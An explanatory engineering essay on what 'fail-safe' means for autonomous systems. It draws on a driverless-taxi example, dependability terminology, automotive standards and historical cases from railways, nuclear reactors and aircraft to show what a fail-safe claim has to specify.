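# Fail-safe design in autonomous systems: its meaning, and how it differs from fault tolerance and safety

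## Faults, failures, risk and systems that act without approval

When a fail-safe system fails in a specified way, it stops performing its function and enters a condition that poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a household burner controller shuts off the gas when it detects a fault, which leaves the house cold but avoids an explosion. Engineers word the definition in several competing ways, but they rely on the same few terms: fault, error, failure, hazard, harm, risk and safety.

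Those terms grew up around machines that a person operated or watched. They now have to serve for machines that nobody watches, and one example of such a machine will do for most purposes. A driverless taxi is travelling down a city street at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a passenger in the back and nobody at the wheel. A sensor at the front measures the distance to whatever is in the lane ahead. The sensor fails. (The taxi is imaginary, and simpler than real ones, which carry several overlapping sensors.)

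### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives a widely used account, drawn from computing, of how a breakdown spreads through a machine. It starts from the idea of a service, which is a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A user can be another system, and components count as systems, so a taxi provides a service to its passenger, and its sensor provides one to the taxi's software.

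A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of the error, so investigators may disagree about whether the cause was the part that broke or the factory that made it.

The car industry has its own definitions of fault and failure in ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, meaning their safety when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) quote them in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. A fault is an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", where an item is roughly the vehicle system under study and an element is a part of it. A failure is the "termination of an intended behavior" because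 a fault has taken effect. Stolte and colleagues treat this definition as equivalent to the one from computing, so a sensor that keeps sending wrong distances has failed, even though it is still running.

Suppose that a connector inside the taxi's sensor has had a hairline crack since it left the factory. The crack is a dormant fault because current still flows through the connector. When the taxi hits a pothole, the crack opens and the fault becomes active. New measurements stop reaching the sensor's memory, which still holds the last good one, showing an empty lane. That stale measurement is an error, so far confined to the sensor. The sensor fails when it sends the measurement out again as if it were new.

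The taxi has not failed yet. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, a component's failure is an external fault for any component that depends on it, so the chain begins again one level up. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. The sensing step delivers the stale measurement, and the understanding step uses it to build a model of the street in which the lane is empty, though the real lane may not be. The deciding step, which may be working perfectly, selects a steady speed, and the acting step carries that out. If the taxi should have braked for something in the lane, the error has affected how the taxi drives, and the taxi itself has failed.

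So the same event is a failure of the sensor and a fault in the taxi. Anyone who reports that "the system failed" has to say which system they mean and where its boundary is.

An error does not always lead to a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether it does depends on the system's structure and behaviour. A second sensor covering the same lane might supply the missing distance. This is redundancy, the usual means of achieving fault tolerance, which is the ability to keep delivering a function despite specified faults. Chance can also prevent a failure. The connector might close again after a tenth of a second, so that a good measurement overwrites the bad one, or the taxi might be standing at a red light, where the software does not need the distance.

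A system can fail without any part breaking. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail. The fault then lies in the specification, and people may discover it only from the consequences. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a real crash with no obvious breakage, in which a robotaxi drove into the back half of an articulated bus it was following. Its sensors had detected the back half, but its tracking system disregarded it and followed only the front half. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers like this, which come from incomplete requirements or from the technical limits of equipment in working order.

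### From failure to harm

A failed sensor does not injure anyone by itself. ISO 26262 defines *malfunctioning behaviour* as a failure or any behaviour that the designers did not intend. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that such behaviour cannot cause harm without a scene around the vehicle. The scene has to include somebody who can get hurt.

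In ISO 26262, *harm* means physical injury or damage to people's health. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that this excludes property damage, which some other standards include (SOTIF is the "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448). A driverless taxi that crushes a parked bicycle has therefore caused no harm under ISO 26262. This narrow definition is tolerable for cars but would be a poor fit for software whose worst mistake is to delete a company's records, so anyone who applies the vocabulary to such software has to widen the definition first.

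A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, but some standards define the term more narrowly than others. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO 21448 replaces malfunctioning behaviour with hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, whatever its cause, so its definition covers the robotaxi behind the bus. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide, defines a hazard only as a "potential source of harm". *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of machine learning in car software, recommends broadening the ISO 26262 definition and points out that a note in the standard limits the narrow wording to the standard's own scope. The broad sense suits autonomous systems better, since much of what can go wrong with them involves no malfunction.

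A *hazardous event* is a hazard combined with an operational situation, meaning the circumstances the vehicle is in at the time. The taxi's hazard is that it is moving at 15 m/s without a current measurement of the lane ahead. This causes no harm on an empty street, but it becomes a hazardous event when a pedestrian is crossing 40 metres ahead, because the taxi would cover that distance in about 2.7 seconds.

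If the taxi can brake at 6 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, its braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 15 metres per second, that is 225/12, or about 19 metres. This leaves 21 of the 40 metres for everything that has to happen before braking, and the taxi covers that distance in about 1.4 seconds. If the brakes come on after one second, the taxi stops about 6 metres short of the pedestrian. If they come on after two seconds, it hits the pedestrian at about 10 metres per second.

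*Risk* combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. The definition doesn't specify how to combine them, and Stolte and colleagues add only that risk must rise when either factor rises. For the taxi, the probability depends on how often connectors crack, how often someone is in the lane when they do, and how long the stale measurement goes unnoticed. The severity depends largely on the speed at impact. A car can therefore pose very little risk or a great deal, whether or not it has a fault.

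*Safety* is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in the given context by society's moral standards. Stolte and colleagues infer that there must be a threshold below which people accept the risk and above which they call the system unsafe. They concede that this is an engineer's view and that a lawyer might ask for zero risk. Measurements of the taxi alone cannot determine the threshold, so a claim that the taxi is safe means little until someone sets one.

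### Acting without approval

When engineers rate a hazard under ISO 26262, they consider its severity, how often vehicles are exposed to the situation, and controllability, which is roughly how well the people involved can still avert the harm. Controllability assumes that people are involved, and Koopman and Widen call it "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. The difficulty extends well beyond this rating scheme. McDermid and colleagues note that aircraft, cars and factory robots have traditionally run under human control or supervision. Many of their safety arguments relied on a person, usually as the last safeguard.

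McDermid and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. Such systems are not new. London's Docklands Light Railway is one, and it has a good safety record, but physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls every train movement. Newer systems work in uncontrolled surroundings, towards goals that nobody has fully specified.

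*Human validation* is a person's approval of an action before the action takes effect. An *autonomous system* selects and carries out actions without human validation of each one. This definition helps in studying failure because it rests on a single fact that can be checked. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what a system is capable of. A highly capable program that must consult its user before every step therefore has low autonomy, while a program that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody looking. In the paper's scheme, the "user" may be another AI program, whose approval may be a useful check but is not human validation.

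When something fails, it is enough to distinguish whether a person approves each action, supervises with the power to interrupt, or is absent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which run from a user who directs everything to a user who only monitors.

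When a person must approve each action, a faulty plan remains a proposal until that person accepts it. If the machine breaks down entirely, it makes no proposals and nothing happens. Wherever doing nothing is harmless, this arrangement gives much of the benefit of a fail-safe with almost no extra work. But someone who sees only the taxi's stale picture of an empty lane will approve a steady speed as readily as the software selected it. Nor can anyone approve steering corrections one by one in a moving car, because the car continues at 15 m/s while it waits for an answer. Designers of software agents often compromise by requiring approval only in specified risky situations, which is the fourth of the five levels. Such an agent is autonomous for only some of its actions, so a description of it has to list them.

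**A person who supervises** works under the opposite default, in which the action goes ahead unless somebody stops it. By the definition above, a car that steers itself while a driver watches is already autonomous, whatever its maker calls it. The supervisor's great advantage is independence, because a safety driver in the taxi can see the pedestrian through the windscreen and brake even if the sensor fails. But the driver has to be paying attention, and has to notice, understand and act within the same 1.4 seconds. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* describes drivers who overrate the automation and stop monitoring the steering, just as more sophisticated assistance makes their corrections more important. Accident records support this. Koopman and Widen cite a US investigation into a pattern of collisions with emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. They attribute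 the eventual recall to a combination of two weaknesses: the automation did not restrict itself to the conditions it was designed for, and it did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

When no person is present, the machine has to do all of this work. Stolte and colleagues note that the safety argument for a highly automated vehicle can no longer include the driver as a fallback layer. McDermid and colleagues similarly observe that even ordinary breakdowns, such as a loss of propulsion or communications, become harder to deal with when nobody is there to manage them. The taxi has to detect that its sensor has failed, select a response, and carry it out with whatever parts still work. Koopman and Widen list other duties, beyond handling emergencies, that fell to the driver by default: coping with things no designer foresaw, keeping the vehicle out of conditions it cannot handle,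 fitting in with other road users, and obeying the law.

Remote staff can take back part of this load. Koopman and Widen regard them as an interim measure, because a large fleet is practical only if its vehicles seldom need help. Remote supervision also stops if the radio link fails. One mass stranding of robotaxis reportedly happened because a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and the vehicles lost communications.

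The taxi has a failed sensor, a passenger who cannot drive it, and perhaps 1.4 seconds to respond. Does it keep working and carry the passenger to the destination? Does it reach a safe state, one in which it poses no unreasonable risk? Is it safe overall, including on days when every part works?

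## Where the idea comes from: railways, reactors and aircraft

Long before driverless taxis existed, railway engineers built equipment that stops a train when part of it breaks, because a stationary train is usually safe. Reactor designers borrowed the approach, although a reactor remains dangerous after it shuts down. Aircraft designers could not use it, because an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, and they gave "fail-safe" another meaning.

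### The brake that applies itself

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake on 13 April 1869. A US court calls it the "plain brake" in an opinion reproduced by OpenJurist. A steam pump compressed air into a reservoir on the locomotive, and a pipe under the cars carried that air to the brakes when the driver wanted to stop. The brakes needed air pressure to engage, so a broken pipe could disable them. In his March 1872 patent, *Improvement in steam-power air-brakes and signals*, Westinghouse acknowledged that a break made the pipe useless from that point to the rear of the train. Cars that came loose on a hill could therefore be left without working air brakes.

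His remedy was to store compressed air on every car. In the 1872 patent, a stem hangs beneath the car and strikes the ground if the car leaves the rails, releasing a spring-loaded catch. If a coupling breaks, a cord pulls tight. Either movement turns a cock that lets the stored air into the brake cylinder. The weakness is that the catch, spring and cord must all work on the day of the accident, perhaps after years of disuse. A companion patent from the same day, *Improvement in steam air-brakes*, has a simpler trigger. One pipe stays full of compressed air while the train runs, and letting the air out of it applies the brakes.

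The mature design used a device called a triple valve on each car. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, in ASME's *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, gives 1872 as the date of the automatic brake, while a brochure from ASME puts the triple valve in 1873. Westinghouse, in *Fluid-Pressure Automatic-Brake Mechanism* (1887), described how the version then in common use worked:

1. While the train runs, the pump keeps the pipe at 65 to 75 pounds per square inch. Air passes from the pipe into each car's reservoir until the two pressures are equal. The brake cylinder is open to the atmosphere, so the brakes are off.
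2. To slow down, the driver lets some air out of the pipe. The reservoir now has the higher pressure, and it pushes a piston in the triple valve across.
3. The piston's movement cuts the reservoir off from the pipe, closes the cylinder's vent and opens a passage from the reservoir to the cylinder. The stored air forces the brake shoes against the wheels.
4. To release the brakes, the driver raises the pressure in the pipe. The piston moves back, the cylinder empties and the reservoir refills.

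A burst hose has the same effect as the driver's action in step 2. The triple valve responds to falling pressure whatever the cause, so nobody has to detect the break, work out what happened or send a command. Ordinary braking uses the same valve and stored air as an emergency stop, so the crew has a good chance of discovering a defect before an emergency occurs.

The early version was slow on freight trains of thirty to fifty cars because all the air had to leave through a single opening on the locomotive. Westinghouse's 1887 improvement gave the valve a further movement. If the pressure dropped suddenly by about 20 pounds per square inch, each car emptied its section of pipe into its own brake cylinder, so a fifty-car train had fifty openings for the air to leave through.

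People could also switch the protection off. The 1887 design has a cock on each car that disables that car's brake while the pipe continues to serve the rest of the train. Without something like this, one defective brake would immobilise the whole train. Each car also has a stop-cock at each end of its pipe, and if a shunter forgets to open one after coupling, the driver cannot control the brakes on the cars behind it.

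A slow leak can defeat the brake too. The groove that fills the reservoir in step 1 also lets air flow back, so if the pipe loses pressure slowly enough, the reservoir loses it at the same rate and the piston never moves. In July 2013 an unattended oil train was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, held partly by air brakes on its locomotives. After a fire, someone shut down the engine running the compressor. The air leaked too slowly to trigger the automatic brake, and the crew had not set enough hand brakes to hold the train. It ran into the town and killed 47 people.

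### The signal that falls to danger

The American inventor William Robinson worked on the related problem of warning a driver that another train was on the line ahead. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922) describes the automatic signal he installed at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. A passing wheel pressed a lever, which closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. Another lever further along the track cleared it.

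The railway was satisfied, but Robinson looked for weak points and found three. If a train broke in two, the front half would clear the signal while the rear half still stood on the line. A train that entered from a siding might never touch the first lever. And if a wire broke or the battery ran down, the signal would show "all clear" whatever was on the track.

He reversed the arrangement in a patent of 20 August 1872, *Improvement in electric-signaling apparatus for railroads*. Insulation divides the track into sections, each perhaps a mile long. Each section has a battery connected to both rails at one end and an electromagnet connected to both at the other. When the section is empty, current runs along one rail, through the magnet and back along the other. The magnet holds the signal clear, either directly or through a relay (a switch operated by a magnet).

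When a train arrives, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path. The American Railway Association works through an example with a relay of 10 ohms and an axle of 0.01 ohms. Current divides between two parallel paths in inverse proportion to their resistance, so the relay receives 0.01/(10 + 0.01), or about a thousandth of the total. That is too little to hold the relay, so it releases and a counterweight swings the signal to danger.

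A dead battery or a broken wire also cuts off current to the relay and produces the same signal as a train. A broken rail usually does too. In June 1876, Robinson demonstrated this to the Emperor of Brazil at West Somerville, near Boston. Workers tore up a rail, and the signal went to danger almost at once and stayed there until they put the rail back.

Long use showed that Robinson was too confident when he claimed in 1874 that any error, from any cause, would be "in behalf of safety". By 1922 the Association could list three causes of a false "proceed" signal with a train in the section: a defective relay, stray current from another source, and poor contact between the wheels and the rails. Railway engineers call such a signal a *wrong-side failure*. In each case the relay stays up when it ought to drop, because it has stuck or is still getting current. Cold weather makes this more likely.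 A relay that releases at 0.1 volts at 70 °F (21 °C) does not release until the voltage falls to 0.085 volts at 0 °F (−18 °C), so a smaller leftover voltage across its coils can keep it up.

The track circuit also stopped trains needlessly. Wet ballast and freshly treated wooden ties leak current from one rail to the other, and enough leakage drops the relay when no train is present. To keep traffic moving, railway staff commonly added batteries to troublesome circuits. This weakened the protection, because the extra current could hold the relay up when a train was present. The Association had "no doubt" that the practice caused many false proceed signals.

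### The driver's hand and the unpowered state

The *dead-man's handle* stops a train if its driver collapses. The driver has to hold down a spring-loaded handle or pedal while the train is moving. If the driver lets go, the spring lifts it, which cuts power to the motors and lets air out of the brake pipe. The drop in air pressure applies the automatic brake.

The device only detects whether a hand or foot is in place, so it can miss a driver who has collapsed. In January 2003, the driver of a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls. The inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. The train reached a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and derailed, killing seven people. Many railways now add a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver does something at regular intervals that an unconscious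 person cannot, such as pressing a button.

The brake, the track circuit and the handle all work on one principle, which engineers call *de-energise to safe*. The train can proceed only while something keeps arriving: air pressure, electric current or the push of a hand. When the supply ends, for any reason, the equipment moves to its stopping position. (Computer security has a counterpart in refusing every request that no rule allows.)

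An "unpowered" system still needs energy to stop. Gravity moves the counterweight, a spring moves the handle, and air that the locomotive compressed earlier applies the brake. The design stores this energy where a break in the supply cannot affect it. If the stored energy drains away, as some of it did above Lac-Mégantic, the unpowered state is no longer safe.

Under this principle, one response covers many faults that take something away, including faults nobody thought of. It does not protect against faults that add something, such as a stray current.

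### Shutting down a reactor

Pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind of nuclear power reactor, use nearly the same principle as railways. Electromagnetic drives hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. If the current fails, or the protection system cuts it, the rods fall into the core and end the chain reaction within a few seconds.

Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had boiling-water reactors, whose control rods enter the core from below, so gravity could not pull them in. Each rod instead had a tank of water under gas pressure. If the valves lost power, they opened and the water pushed the rod up into the core. Like the reservoir on a railway car, the tank stored the energy for stopping close to where it was needed.

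A reactor that has stopped still produces heat, because the radioactive fragments of split atoms go on decaying. A standard approximation, which the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner developed in the 1940s, gives the fraction of the original power that remains:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, T is how long it had been running and t is the time since it stopped, both in seconds. After a year of running, the formula gives about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. Unit 1 at Fukushima produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power. One per cent of that is about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away about six kilograms of water a second.

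An earthquake struck on 11 March 2011 while Units 1, 2 and 3 were running. The rods went in and the chain reactions stopped, as designed. The earthquake also cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but diesel generators started and powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out the generators or the switchgear that distributed their power. In Units 1 and 2, it also disabled the battery supply. Over the next few days, the fuel in all three reactors overheated and melted. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in several of the reactor buildings.

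Unit 1 had a cooling system, the *isolation condenser*, that seemed well suited to a power cut because it needed no pump. Steam from the reactor could pass through pipes in a tank of water, condense there and run back under gravity. The system had valves that would close if one of its pipes broke, to stop radioactive steam escaping. The circuits that checked for a broken pipe needed battery power, and the designers had made them respond to a loss of that power as they would to a break. So when the flood disabled the batteries, the circuits signalled the valves to close.

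The operators had been turning the condensers on and off by hand and happened to have them off at that moment, so the closing signal was not the only reason cooling stopped. But closing the valves was still the wrong response, because it is safe when a pipe is leaking but dangerous when the core has no other cooling. A designer who makes a valve move to its "safe" position on loss of power has to choose which hazard to guard against.

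### Aircraft that cannot stop

The main danger to an aircraft structure is *fatigue*, the growth of cracks under repeated loading. Each flight bends the wings and inflates the cabin, and a load that the metal could easily carry once may break it after thousands of repetitions.

In *safe-life* design, engineers try to retire a part before this happens. They load specimens repeatedly until the specimens fail, divide the measured life by a factor that allows for variation between parts, and use the answer as the part's maximum life. Safety depends on that estimate, because the method makes no provision for a part that cracks early.

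The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in passenger service, showed how wrong such an estimate could be. The manufacturer had pressurised a section of the cabin more than 16,000 times before it failed. But one Comet broke up near Elba in January 1954 after about 1,290 pressurised flights, and another was lost off southern Italy that April after about 900. The two accidents killed 56 people. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government laboratory, then placed a third Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate repeated flights. A fatigue crack at the corner of an opening caused the cabin to burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights.

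The manufacturer's test gave misleading results because De Havilland had earlier loaded the same cabin section to twice its working pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal slightly around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in a new aircraft.

In the mid-1950s American regulators began to accept an alternative, which they called *fail-safe* structure. The designer had to show that if one main member failed, the remaining structure could still carry a specified load. For example, a spar, the main beam of a wing or tail, might have several members side by side, or straps across the skin might stop a crack from spreading. By today's definitions this is fault tolerance, because the wing keeps working after the member fails.

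The arrangement provides time, but somebody has to find the damage within it. American rules required the structure to survive the fatigue failure or "obvious partial failure" of a single main member. The word "obvious" mattered because a broken member deep inside a tailplane may go unnoticed.

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 cargo aircraft was approaching Lusaka, in Zambia, when its right horizontal tailplane came off. All six people on board died. Fatigue had broken the upper member of the tailplane's rear spar, and the structure that was supposed to take over its load failed as well. British investigators blamed metal fatigue together with inadequate fail-safe design, and also criticised the assessment and inspection of the tailplane. When operators checked 521 aircraft with the same type of tailplane, they found fatigue cracks in the rear spars of 38.

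Even a sound fail-safe structure would have had trouble with an unnoticed break. After the first member breaks, the others carry more load than usual and may start to crack sooner. The aircraft then relies on a safe life again, but one that nobody has calculated.

The accident strengthened the case for *damage tolerance*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote into its rules for new airliners in 1978. Designers now had to treat cracks as something to expect and show that inspectors would find them in time. A common starting point for the calculation is the Paris law:

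da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left-hand side is the growth in crack length, a, per loading cycle, N. ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies during a cycle, and engineers find the constants C and m by testing the material. Under a steady pattern of loads, ΔK rises as the crack gets longer, so growth accelerates.

Suppose the calculation shows that inspectors can reliably find a particular crack after 20,000 flights, and that the structure will no longer carry its required load after 32,000. That leaves 12,000 flights to find it. Inspecting every 6,000 flights gives inspectors at least two chances, while inspecting every 15,000 might give them none. Safe-life design is still used for parts such as landing gear, where a crack can become dangerous while it is still too small to find reliably.

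### What stopping safely took for granted

Later engineers therefore inherited two meanings of "fail-safe". On the railway it means that a failure makes the machine stop safely, while in aircraft structures it means that the structure keeps carrying its load after one part has broken. The railway meaning is more common outside aviation, and it relied on conditions that railway engineers seldom needed to state.

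Fail-safe design relied on engineers knowing in advance which state was safe, and on that state staying safe for as long as necessary. Even on a railway, brakes alone do not ensure this. A train that stops on an open line is protected from the next train because the track circuit beneath it holds the signal behind it at danger. Fukushima's reactors shut down as designed, but they stayed safe only while the cooling pumps had power.

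The possible failures were also few and physical. Hoses burst, wires broke and batteries ran down, and nearly all of these reduced a pressure or a current. An engineer could list them and arrange for each one to put the equipment into a safe state. The taxi's sensor from the previous section is a harder case because it keeps sending a stale measurement at full power, so there is no drop in pressure or current to release a weight or a spring.

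Finally, a person was there to take over. In an 1872 circular, Robinson proposed putting small locked boxes on the telegraph poles beside the line. After an accident, the conductor could walk to the nearest box, unlock it and press a key to set danger signals in front of and behind the train. The automatic brake also depended on the crew. Once it had stopped the train, somebody had to walk back along the cars, find the burst hose and decide when it was safe to move.

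## What a claim to be fail-safe says

If a company advertises its driverless taxi as fail-safe, a buyer still does not know what the taxi will do when its front sensor breaks. Engineers disagree about what the term means, well beyond the split between railways and aircraft, and some of their definitions contradict each other.

### Definitions that disagree

The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition attaches the most conditions. According to Stolte and colleagues, the agency's *Safety Related Terms for Advanced Nuclear Plants* (1991) defines a component or system as fail-safe if its failure leads directly to a safe condition, and applies the term only to a stated kind of failure in a stated situation. The valves at Fukushima that closed when the batteries died were fail-safe for a loss of power while a pipe was leaking, but not for a loss of power while the core had no other cooling.

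Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system only by the consequences of its failures. Those failures must all be minor, to an acceptable extent, and a failure is minor if the harm it does is about as great as the benefit of correct service. The system does not have to stop or reach any particular state. A music player that occasionally crashes would qualify, although nobody designed it to fail safely.

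In a textbook on real-time systems (computers that have to respond by a deadline), Hermann Kopetz requires a fail-safe system to detect the failure, identify a safe state and reach it quickly. He adds that the safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. If the computer steering a taxi switches itself off, the computer itself is harmless, but the taxi is still moving at 15 metres per second.

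NASA's 2019 safety requirements for the International Space Station use "fail-safe" more loosely, to mean either ending an operation safely or keeping it under control after a failure. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, writing in 2008 about principles of engineering safety, use the word for a system "designed not to fail" and call a system that behaves safely after a failure "safe fail". Stolte and colleagues point out that Möller and Hansson cite the IAEA document, whose definition contradicts their own.

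Suppose one taxi brakes to a stop when its front sensor fails, while another switches to a spare sensor and completes the trip. Kopetz would call the first taxi fail-safe. Möller and Hansson would call it "safe fail", and their definition of "fail-safe" fits the second taxi better. NASA's wording could cover both, and Avižienis and colleagues would judge each taxi by how much harm it does. A city that orders "fail-safe" taxis could therefore receive either kind, and the supplier could cite a respectable source for calling it fail-safe.

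The railway meaning is the most useful of these for machines that nobody watches, but it needs the IAEA's restriction to stated failures and situations. Anyone who makes such a claim has to establish five things:

1. which failures the claim covers, and in which situations;
2. that a safe state exists and the system can still reach it after those failures;
3. that the system detects the failures, or has a mechanism that works without detection;
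4. that the change to the safe state finishes before the hazard causes harm;
5. that the system stays in that state until someone or something deliberately releases it.

### Which failures

Faults can occur together, so a list of single faults does not fully specify what a fail-safe claim covers. A system with 30 possible faults has 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations in all. Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing every combination is "challenging to say the least", and note that car engineers regularly assume one fault at a time, which leaves 30 cases in this example. Under that assumption, one case the design does not handle invalidates a claim about the whole system.

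Some engineers reject the restriction to listed failures. The standards body ASTM International limits its definition of "fail-safe" to normal and expected failure modes. ASTM's proposal *WK93066* (2024) would remove this limit, on the grounds that the condition should hold at all times, whatever the failure mode. The proposal also notes a mismatch with EN 13814, the European standard for amusement rides. The objection is strong for roller coasters, because a failure can injure riders whether or not the designers expected it. A manufacturer who writes the list can also leave out inconvenient failures for commercial reasons.

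No known mechanism meets the stricter demand, though. Even the automatic railway brake, which covers many faults that nobody listed, does not respond to a slow leak. The brake does suggest a better way to write the list, which is to describe failures by their effect. "Any event that stops new measurements from reaching the taxi's software" covers a cracked connector, a cut cable, a dead power supply and causes nobody has thought of. A regulator can see that this claim still excludes a sensor that reports wrong distances on time, whereas people discover the gap in an unlimited claim through an accident.

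The robotaxi that drove into the articulated bus shows a larger gap in what a fail-safe claim covers. Stolte and colleagues' definitions assume that designers have specified the system adequately and taken all its technical limits into account. A claim based on these definitions covers breakdowns, but not a system that misreads the street while all its parts are working. Such misreadings may account for a large share of the danger from an autonomous system.

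### A safe state within reach

A system is fail-safe only if a safe state exists in the situation where the failure happens and the equipment needed to reach that state survives the failure. Stolte and colleagues add that nobody can judge a state's safety in isolation. A taxi that pulls over after a fault may force other drivers to adapt, so whether it is safe there depends partly on what they do.

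Some machines cannot be made safe just by stopping, and their fail-safe response can be almost as demanding as the original task. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. The hazards listed by its engineers include flying too close to a surface, hitting equipment or other objects and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. If the drone cut its motors in flight, it would fall. To fail safely, it still needs its motors, enough battery charge and a usable record of where it has been, so a failure in any of these can prevent it from reaching a safe state as well as from doing its task.

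One machine may also need several safe states. The same report describes a French army challenge in which vehicle crews work with ground robots. The proposed behaviour is for a robot to stop and warn the operator if it cannot find a way forward, and to go back the way it came if it loses communication. Guarantees for these behaviours remain an open question. A robot that loses both its route and its radio link would need a third behaviour, because it can neither warn anyone nor count on finding its way back.

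A claim to be fail-safe applies only in situations where a safe state exists, because no state is safe everywhere. A stationary taxi is reasonably safe in a parking bay but very unsafe on a level crossing. Designers can keep the machine in situations where a safe state exists, for example by not letting the taxi enter a crossing until there is room on the far side. Where they cannot, as with an airliner in flight, the machine has to keep working after the failure, and calling it fail-safe in the railway sense would be false.

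### Noticing the failure

Kopetz requires a fail-safe system to detect its own failures. Under the IAEA's definition, a failure leads "directly" to a safe condition, which fits a train brake that has no detector. Stolte and colleagues cite other work in which the system reaches a safe state passively or is brought there by something outside it. These routes can go wrong in different ways. A passive mechanism has few parts, but it responds only to the physical change that drives it.

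The broken sensor keeps transmitting, so the taxi has to detect the failure. One method is to number the measurements. If the number stops rising, the software is receiving old data. The part of the sensor that takes the measurements has to add the number. If the part that sends messages adds it, the number will go on rising even when the sensor keeps sending the same stale distance.

Software can also imitate the railway principle. The brake controller could let the taxi move only while it receives a fresh "continue" message every 50 milliseconds, and apply the brakes when the messages stop. Engineers call such a device a *watchdog*. It responds the same way to a crashed program, a broken cable and a dead computer, but it doesn't protect against a program that keeps sending "continue" on time when the taxi should stop.

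A detector can fail, and so can any second detector added to monitor it. Designers can avoid an endless chain of detectors by making a detector's most likely failures have the same effect as an alarm, as when a watchdog's cable breaks. Some failures can still go undetected, such as a watchdog jamming in the "continue" position. A claim to be fail-safe therefore needs a figure for *detection coverage*, the share of failures that the system's own checks detect, and this figure must account for failures of the checks themselves.

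### The time available

In ISO 26262, the *fault-tolerant time interval* is the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and complete its reaction within that time. Despite the name, the interval matters as much for fail-safe designs as for fault-tolerant ones, because it measures how long a fault can last before it endangers people.

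The end of the interval needs care. A taxi that is driving blind towards a pedestrian is already a hazardous event by the definition given earlier, which would make the interval zero. For the taxi, a more practical end point is the last moment at which braking still prevents the collision. With the pedestrian at distance d, speed v and deceleration a, the time until that moment is

t = d/v − v/2a

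The first term is how long the taxi would take to reach the pedestrian at constant speed. The second is how long it would take, at that same speed, to cover its braking distance. For a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the results are:

| Speed | Road and deceleration | Braking distance | Time before braking must start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m/s | dry, 6 m/s² | 8 m | 3.2 s |
| 15 m/s | dry, 6 m/s² | 19 m | 1.4 s |
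| 15 m/s | wet, 4 m/s² | 28 m | 0.8 s |
| 20 m/s | dry, 6 m/s² | 33 m | 0.3 s |

Suppose the sensor takes 20 measurements a second and the software declares a failure after three missed measurements in a row. Detection then takes at most 0.15 seconds. If selecting the response takes another 0.15 seconds and building up brake pressure takes 0.3, braking starts after 0.6 seconds. On a dry road at 15 m/s, the taxi stops about 12 metres short of the pedestrian. At 20 m/s, with the same equipment and the same fault, the taxi hits the pedestrian at about 8 m/s.

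The number of missed measurements that triggers braking can be too low or too high. Sensors occasionally drop a measurement when nothing is wrong, so a design that reacts to too few missed measurements would brake hard for no reason. If the designers wait for 20 missed measurements instead of three, detection takes up to a second and braking starts after 1.45 seconds. At 15 m/s on a dry road, the taxi is then still moving at about 2.5 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian.

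The interval changes with speed, weather and the position of pedestrians, so it is arguably not a property of the taxi. A pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead leaves no time, because the braking distance alone is 19 metres. Designers deal with this by choosing the worst situation the claim will cover and limiting the taxi's speed to suit it. The claim then has to include the speed limit and the assumed distance.

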